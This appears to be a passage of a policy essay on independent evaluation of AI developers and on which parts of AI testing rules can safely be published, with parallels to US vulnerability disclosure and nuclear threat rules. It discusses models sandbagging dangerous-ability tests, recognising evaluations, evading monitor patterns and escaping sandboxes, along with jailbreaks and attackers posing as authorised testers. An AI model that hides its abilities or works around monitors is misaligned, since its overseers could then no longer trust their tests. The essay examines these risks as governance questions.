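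| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, as far as the company allows | The company; the evaluator can publish what its contract permits, or leave | The company limits access, interviews and publication |
| Confidential filing | A regulator | The regulator, if it has the power and the staff | Officials ignore the filing or strike a private deal |
| Briefing to legislators | Those invited, if the company chooses to tell them | The legislature, through hearings, subpoenas or new laws | Executives choose what to tell, and nobody keeps a public record |

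An auditor can check whether conduct follows a rule more thoroughly than any outsider can, but somebody has to pay for the work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators needed "a viable business model". An auditor that depends on one developer for future fees has a reason to judge that developer leniently.

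Google has proposed a regulatory organisation that would set standards and oversee audits before developers release their most advanced models. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that the companies would also supply much of its expertise and sit on its governing body. Google wants the organisation to balance safety with "speed to market in a global race", so it might struggle to justify delaying a release. Even so, shared funding has an advantage over the usual arrangement, because no single developer could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

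A regulator that receives confidential filings may have legal powers that an auditor lacks, but the public can't tell whether officials act on what they read. California has one adviser to review its summaries of internal use. Powerful officials can also settle matters privately. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A company in such talks has a strong incentive to please the official, and other companies can't see what it offered.

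Legislators can pass laws and question executives under oath, but a private briefing may not lead to either. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives spoke to senators. The Senate has released no full record. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), the report that followed emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive election content and high-risk systems then failed, despite support from both parties.

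Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, saying that neither the public nor the press understood the proposals well enough to push for them. They had opposed the closed meetings from the start, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, so it is hard to know how much difference open hearings would have made. The forums also concerned AI policy in general, not any one company's rules. But they show how a legislature can hear a great deal from an industry without giving voters anything to check. Rotenberg, who testified before the 9/11 Commission, notes that the commission recognised the importance of public hearings even on national security.

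### How far have the embedded evaluators got?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising the same for OpenAI. By late November, both companies had chosen evaluators, but OpenAI had offered much less access than Altman had promised, and Anthropic had not yet settled important terms.

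The right to publish was an early point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators would decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

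The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But a fact about how a company trains its model can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of a danger.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, Tom's Guide reported. In an open letter in September, evaluators had asked that developers not be assessed by anyone who has other significant business with them. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, which also calls for independent control of findings,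 broad access and protection from retaliation. Accenture may do careful work, but it doesn't meet the letter's condition on business ties. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI decides which employees it may freely talk to |
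| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | It can't publish results about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct faults | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

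Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Such an employee who wanted to report quietly that her team had ignored a rule would therefore have to reveal herself to OpenAI, which had dismissed three people a few weeks earlier in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

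OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Both points are fair, and OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it gives different assessors very different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, though other critics have made similar complaints.

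Even evaluators who guard their independence feel some pressure. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less need to consider whether developers would keep inviting outsiders.

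Because Altman had made his promise publicly, researchers could compare it with OpenAI's terms within a day of the announcement. Tomek Korbak, another of the three dismissed researchers, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". The critics could show that the terms fell short of the promise, but they could not make OpenAI change them.

Under the agreements, none of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This is the check that a published rule most needs. Apollo will look for signs that models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, but this concerns the models' conduct more than the staff's. Transluce may come closer to checking OpenAI's compliance in early 2027, when it hopes to spend about eight more weeks at OpenAI and learn how test results affect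 decisions to release a model.

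## Can the rules be published without helping misuse or spoiling the tests?

Developers could publish most of their testing rules with little risk. Knowing who approves a test, or when staff must stop it, gives an attacker almost nothing to use. Publishing test tasks and passwords is riskier because they lose their value once the wrong people have them. It is less clear whether developers should publish monitoring methods and capability thresholds. The US government has faced similar choices over the software flaws its agencies exploit and the attacks that nuclear plants must withstand. In both cases it now publishes an outline and withholds the details.

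### Four possible harms

People who object to publication often treat four different harms as one. Each harm applies to different layers of the rules, so a good reason to hide one layer may not justify hiding another.

| Harm | Layers it mainly affects | Example of a damaging detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn where safeguards are weak | Operating procedure; test content | The kinds of network traffic that a monitor ignores |
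| Impostors learn how to pass as authorised testers | Operating procedure | The wording that gets a model or a help desk to treat someone as a tester |
| Developers tune a model to a threshold or test | Capability thresholds; test content | The score at which a government review begins |
| Test material gets into training data and models recognise it | Test content | The tasks and their answers |

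The table leaves out the general policy because it contains so little that anyone could exploit. For example, publishing a promise to review every model before staff use it doesn't help anyone get past the review.

*No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) describes the usual worry that publishing the weaknesses found by red-teaming may give attackers "a blueprint for exploitation". This worry applies more to findings than to rules, since attackers can use a published prompt that gets past a filter until the developer fixes the filter.

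Detailed knowledge of a safeguard seems to help people beat it. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers with methods such as hiding requests in ciphers, and found "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. But these testers could use the systems themselves, which helps far more than reading about them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that even a description of how a developer stress-tests its classifiers could expose vulnerabilities, though their examples involve invited testers rather than criminals.

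In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, partly by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive tests. The hackers didn't need a published rulebook to invent this story, but one might have made it more convincing by supplying the name of a real testing programme or the wording of a real authorisation. Those details would be much less useful to impostors if permission depended on an account that staff had checked rather than on anything a user typed.

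A developer that knows the score at which a government review begins can stay below it in two ways. It can stop improving the model's hacking ability, which is more or less the rule's purpose, or it can train the model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability. Volkswagen admitted to something similar in 2015. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer hiding a dangerous ability from a government in this way, so the evidence is mostly about incentives.

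The risk that a developer will tune its model to pass a test is a reason to keep the test secret only when someone else sets it. A developer that sets its own threshold already knows it, so hiding the threshold from the public wouldn't prevent the developer from cheating.

The evidence is firmer that test material gets into training data. Models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a public set of test tasks, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. A model that has seen the answers scores better than its ability warrants. In a safety test, a model that recognises the test may also behave better than it would elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues say the test scores developers report should include scores for awareness of being evaluated.

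Very detailed rules could cause a milder form of the same problem. If a developer published the exact layout of its sandboxes, a later model might learn to tell a sandbox from a real network. The developer therefore has a reason to leave out the layout, but it can still publish the rule that every test must run in a sandbox.

### Designs and keys

Cryptographers try to rely on as few secrets as possible. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as they don't have the key. Many people have to use the same cipher, so its design is likely to leak, and replacing it is expensive, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it quickly. Publishing the design also gives outsiders a chance to find its faults before an enemy does.

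Much of a testing rulebook, like the design of a cipher, should work even if outsiders know it. A developer should expect it to leak, because staff, contractors and outside evaluators all need to know the procedure, and parts of it go into the instructions for the model under test. For example, if two people must approve each test through accounts that only they control, an impostor who has read the rule still needs access to both accounts.

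Test tasks need to stay secret, because a test stops working once the wrong people have its tasks. Using the tasks can expose them. If a government tests a model on the developer's servers, for example, the developer may be able to record every question. Experts may then need months to write a new set.

The principle also fits AI safeguards badly. The best ciphers have survived years of public attack, whereas skilled testers keep finding ways past classifiers and monitors. Hiding the details of a weak safeguard can give the developer time to repair it, but that protection is temporary.

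Publishing part of a test can help catch cheating. A government could write 200 tasks of similar difficulty, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. A model that had gained nothing from the published tasks should do about equally well on both halves. If it solved 90 of the public tasks and 60 of the secret ones, it had probably trained on the public half or on something very similar. With 100 tasks in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 tasks at most about 5% of the time. If the model solved 30 public tasks and 60 secret ones, the developer might have trained it to fail the tasks it knew about. The comparison wouldn't catch a model trained to do badly at the whole subject, and it works only if the secret half stays out of the developer's records.

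### Software flaws that the government keeps

When an American agency discovers a flaw that a software company doesn't know about, it can tell the company, which can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for hacking. Since 2010 agencies have been supposed to choose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they weigh the competing interests ("equities") and vote if they can't agree.

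The government kept even the existence of the process secret for four years. In 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long been exploiting Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the government denied this and revealed the process to support its denial.

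The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the records in May 2014 and sued in July. The government first withheld the main document in full, then released a redacted copy in September 2015. Jennifer Hudson, an official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, then defended the redactions in a statement to the court, *Declaration of Jennifer L. Hudson* (Hudson, 2015). She predicted "serious damage to the national security" if the government had to reveal certain participating agencies, the timelines or the specific considerations in a decision. She argued that foreign spies could use the list of agencies to choose whom to recruit. If they knew how quickly the government responded to a flaw, they could plan how to exploit it as fully as possible before then.

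Her reasons were specific and plausible, but the government soon disclosed some of what she had argued for withholding. In January 2016 it released a much fuller version, in which it admitted that agencies use flaws offensively. EFF pointed out that officials had sworn a few weeks earlier that even this admission could do serious damage.

In March 2016 the judge in the lawsuit upheld the remaining redactions, including the names of some small government bodies, although he found that question "close", according to the Justice Department's *Elec. Frontier Found. v. NSA* (2016). The White House still published a revised charter for the process 20 months later.

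FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reported that the charter revealed which agencies take part and what they must consider. EFF noted that it also gave the timeline, and that the government no longer claimed that publishing any of this would harm national security. The individual flaws stayed secret. Digital Watch's *The White House releases details on its vulnerability disclosure process* reported that an annex on exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations also stayed secret.

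Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave his reasons in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He wanted Americans to have confidence in the process, but he compared the flaws themselves to weapons that the government must guard closely. He separated the rule for making decisions about flaws from the flaws themselves, much as Kerckhoffs separated the design from the key.

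No official seems to have reported any harm from the charter. That is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because a foreign service that had used the charter to recruit someone wouldn't announce it, and the American government might not either. The decision to publish is better evidence, since the people who made it could read the classified objections. But by 2017 much of the process was already public, so the rest was worth less to a spy than in 2015. Still, the history is a reason to ask officials for details when they predict "grave damage" from releasing the AI testing framework.

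Publication was useful because critics could read the exceptions and object to them. EFF warned that "sensitive operations" could cover almost any offensive use of a flaw, and that agencies could avoid a review by signing a nondisclosure agreement with the flaw's seller. The FBI had already avoided a review this way when it broke into an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting.

Secrecy also kept almost everyone outside the government from noticing that most agencies weren't following its detailed rule for reviewing flaws. A former White House cybersecurity adviser told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that it wasn't passing those reviews up to the National Security Council.

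The charter didn't let the public check how agencies used the process. Officials had said that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but gave no totals. Congress later required yearly public figures. By early 2025 the government had released them for only one year, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten that they had held back in earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number they kept, which would be about four if they disclosed 90% of the total and 39 if they disclosed half.

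The White House charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, also describes options between telling everyone and telling no one. Agencies can advise certain organisations on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, or tell allied governments about it in secret. An AI developer could do the same with a weakness found through red-teaming. For example, it could tell other developers to check their sandboxes for a certain kind of fault before it published the technique its model had used to escape.

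### The attack that a nuclear plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American nuclear plants to be able to defend themselves against a design basis threat, which its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* calls a general description of the attackers that a plant's security must defeat "with high assurance". This description has been in the public regulations since 1979.

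The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its design basis threat rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the public text covers attackers who are willing to kill or die, know which equipment to hit and may have help from an insider. They may come in one group or several, by land or water, and may use a vehicle bomb. The number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bomb appear only in separate documents, which are restricted to people with clearance and a need to know.

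The commission wanted to tell the public what kinds of attack the plants must withstand, but it did not want to weaken their security. Anyone who knew the exact number of attackers in the rule could try to bring more. Keeping the numbers in separate documents also lets the commission update them as the threat changes without rewriting the regulation, as long as the new numbers stay within its terms.

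Publishing the outline let outsiders correct it. The commission received 919 comments on its draft, and some commenters said that the draft failed to deal with cyberattacks. The commission agreed and added cyberattack to the final rule, citing public comment among its reasons. In about 820 of the comments, people asked for protection against aircraft, such as shields of steel beams and cables around the plants. The commission refused, answering that stopping an aircraft was a job for the military and other federal agencies, while plants had to limit the damage from a crash. Those who had asked for shields could still see that the rule left out aircraft and read why.

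They had less success on the number of attackers. Several people said that plants should prepare for as many as 19, the number of hijackers in 2001. The commission disagreed and described a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks, but it wouldn't give its own figure, so readers couldn't tell whether it was close to 19 or far below. The new text also dropped the phrases "several persons" and "small group", which the commission considered too vague, so the public learned even less about the number than before.

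No known attack on an American plant seems to have relied on the outline, but such attacks are so rare that this proves little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) kept to the same division when it revised its guidance on the threat, withholding it from the public but making it available to the affected plants and to others with clearance and a need to know.

Everyone who has to meet the nuclear rule can therefore read it in full. Letting developers read the full text would be a sensible minimum for the parts of an AI testing framework they have to follow, such as how to log access to a model under review. Showing them the test tasks would be a bad idea, because they could then train their models to pass or fail them. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem because they want plant operators to learn the size of the imagined attack and build defences to match.

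### An eight-line rulebook

The table applies these distinctions to an invented company that runs hacking tests on its unreleased models. "File" means that a regulator or outside auditor can read the line but the public can't. The lines are sorted by the harm that publishing them could do, not by what the law requires or lets a company redact.

| Line | The company's rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
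| Approver | The head of safety and a board member must both approve each test | Publish the posts, not the names | An impostor who knows the rule still needs both approvals; names would show thieves whom to target |
| Eligible models | Testers may use a model without safeguards only if the approvers record why the ordinary version won't do | Publish | The rule reveals nothing about what any model can do |
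| Permitted targets | Testers and models may attack only listed machines whose owners have agreed in writing | Publish the rule and file the list | Other companies learn that their systems are off limits; the list could guide a thief |
| Monitoring | A program reads the model's reasoning and network traffic, and alerts a person when it finds any of 12 patterns | File | An auditor needs the patterns to judge the monitor; an attacker or a model could avoid them |
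| Stop conditions | The person on duty stops the run if the model reaches an unlisted machine or the monitor fails | Publish | Staff and outside testers need to know it, and it doesn't help anyone escape detection |
| Thresholds | If a model solves 40% of the network tasks unaided, staff need special permission to use it | Publish, though this is contested | Outsiders can check whether the company acts on its own results |
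| Test items | 200 network tasks with their answers | Keep secret, but let an auditor inspect them on the premises | Publication would spoil the test |
| System credentials | Passwords and access keys for the test network | Keep secret from everyone outside | Nobody needs them to judge the rules, and every copy is another thing to steal |

Several of these decisions are open to argument. The monitoring line covers both which tests the company monitors and what the monitor looks for. There is a good case for publishing the list of monitored tests, which might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the July attack. But the list would also help an insider or a thief work out what isn't monitored. The company could file the list first, fix any gaps the auditor finds and then publish it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay for details of how internal models relate to public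 ones.

The stop conditions are safe to publish because they name events without giving numerical limits. If a rule allowed the monitor to fail for 60 seconds before anyone had to act, a model that had read the rule would know it had almost a minute before anyone had to respond. The company could publish the event and file the number confidentially. Staff would still need to know the number, so the company should assume that a model with access to internal documents might find it.

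The public mainly needs to know that the approvers don't report to the person who wants the test to go ahead, and it can learn that from their positions. Some people might also want the approvers' names so that they could hold a particular person responsible, but an auditor can mostly do that by checking the signatures.

Test items may not need to stay secret forever. Once the company replaces a task, it could publish the old one so that outsiders can judge whether the test measured what the company claimed. This would work for a task about breaking into software that everyone has since repaired, but not for one containing useful instructions for making a biological weapon, which would be just as dangerous after the test.

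### The dispute over thresholds

Those who want thresholds published can point to other safety rules. A Semafor column about the federal AI framework pointed out in August 2026 that there are no secret methods for approving medicines or secret tests for car safety. If thresholds are secret, developers also have to guess what they are, and unequal treatment is hard to spot. The state laws on AI safety already use a public threshold, measured in computing operations. A developer could avoid it by using slightly fewer operations, but legislators accepted that risk to have a threshold everyone can see.

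The case against publication is stronger for a measure of dangerous ability than for a measure of computing power, because a developer may be able to make a capable model score badly but can't easily make a large training run look small. The same Semafor column argued that the federal framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what new models can do. It said this information could help the government in both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and that the government would want to keep it private.

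These objections barely apply to the invented company's rule. The company chose the 40% itself, so publishing the number wouldn't make it easier for the company to cheat. An attacker might learn that models below 40% have lighter controls, but would still need to gain access to one. A better objection is that the number means little by itself, since the company could write tasks so hard that no model would reach 40%. The company could answer this by letting an auditor read the tasks and report on their difficulty.

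Whether to publish a government threshold is harder to judge, because the developer under review has a reason to cheat. Much depends on whether testers can uncover an ability that a model has learned to hide. They can try training a copy of the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. If that worked reliably, a developer would gain little from knowing the threshold. If it doesn't, secrecy offers some protection, but less as officials use the threshold. A company might submit three models that score 30%, 35% and 45% on its own tests and learn that only the last one is covered. It would then know roughly where the threshold is, while a new competitor that had never submitted a model would still have to guess.
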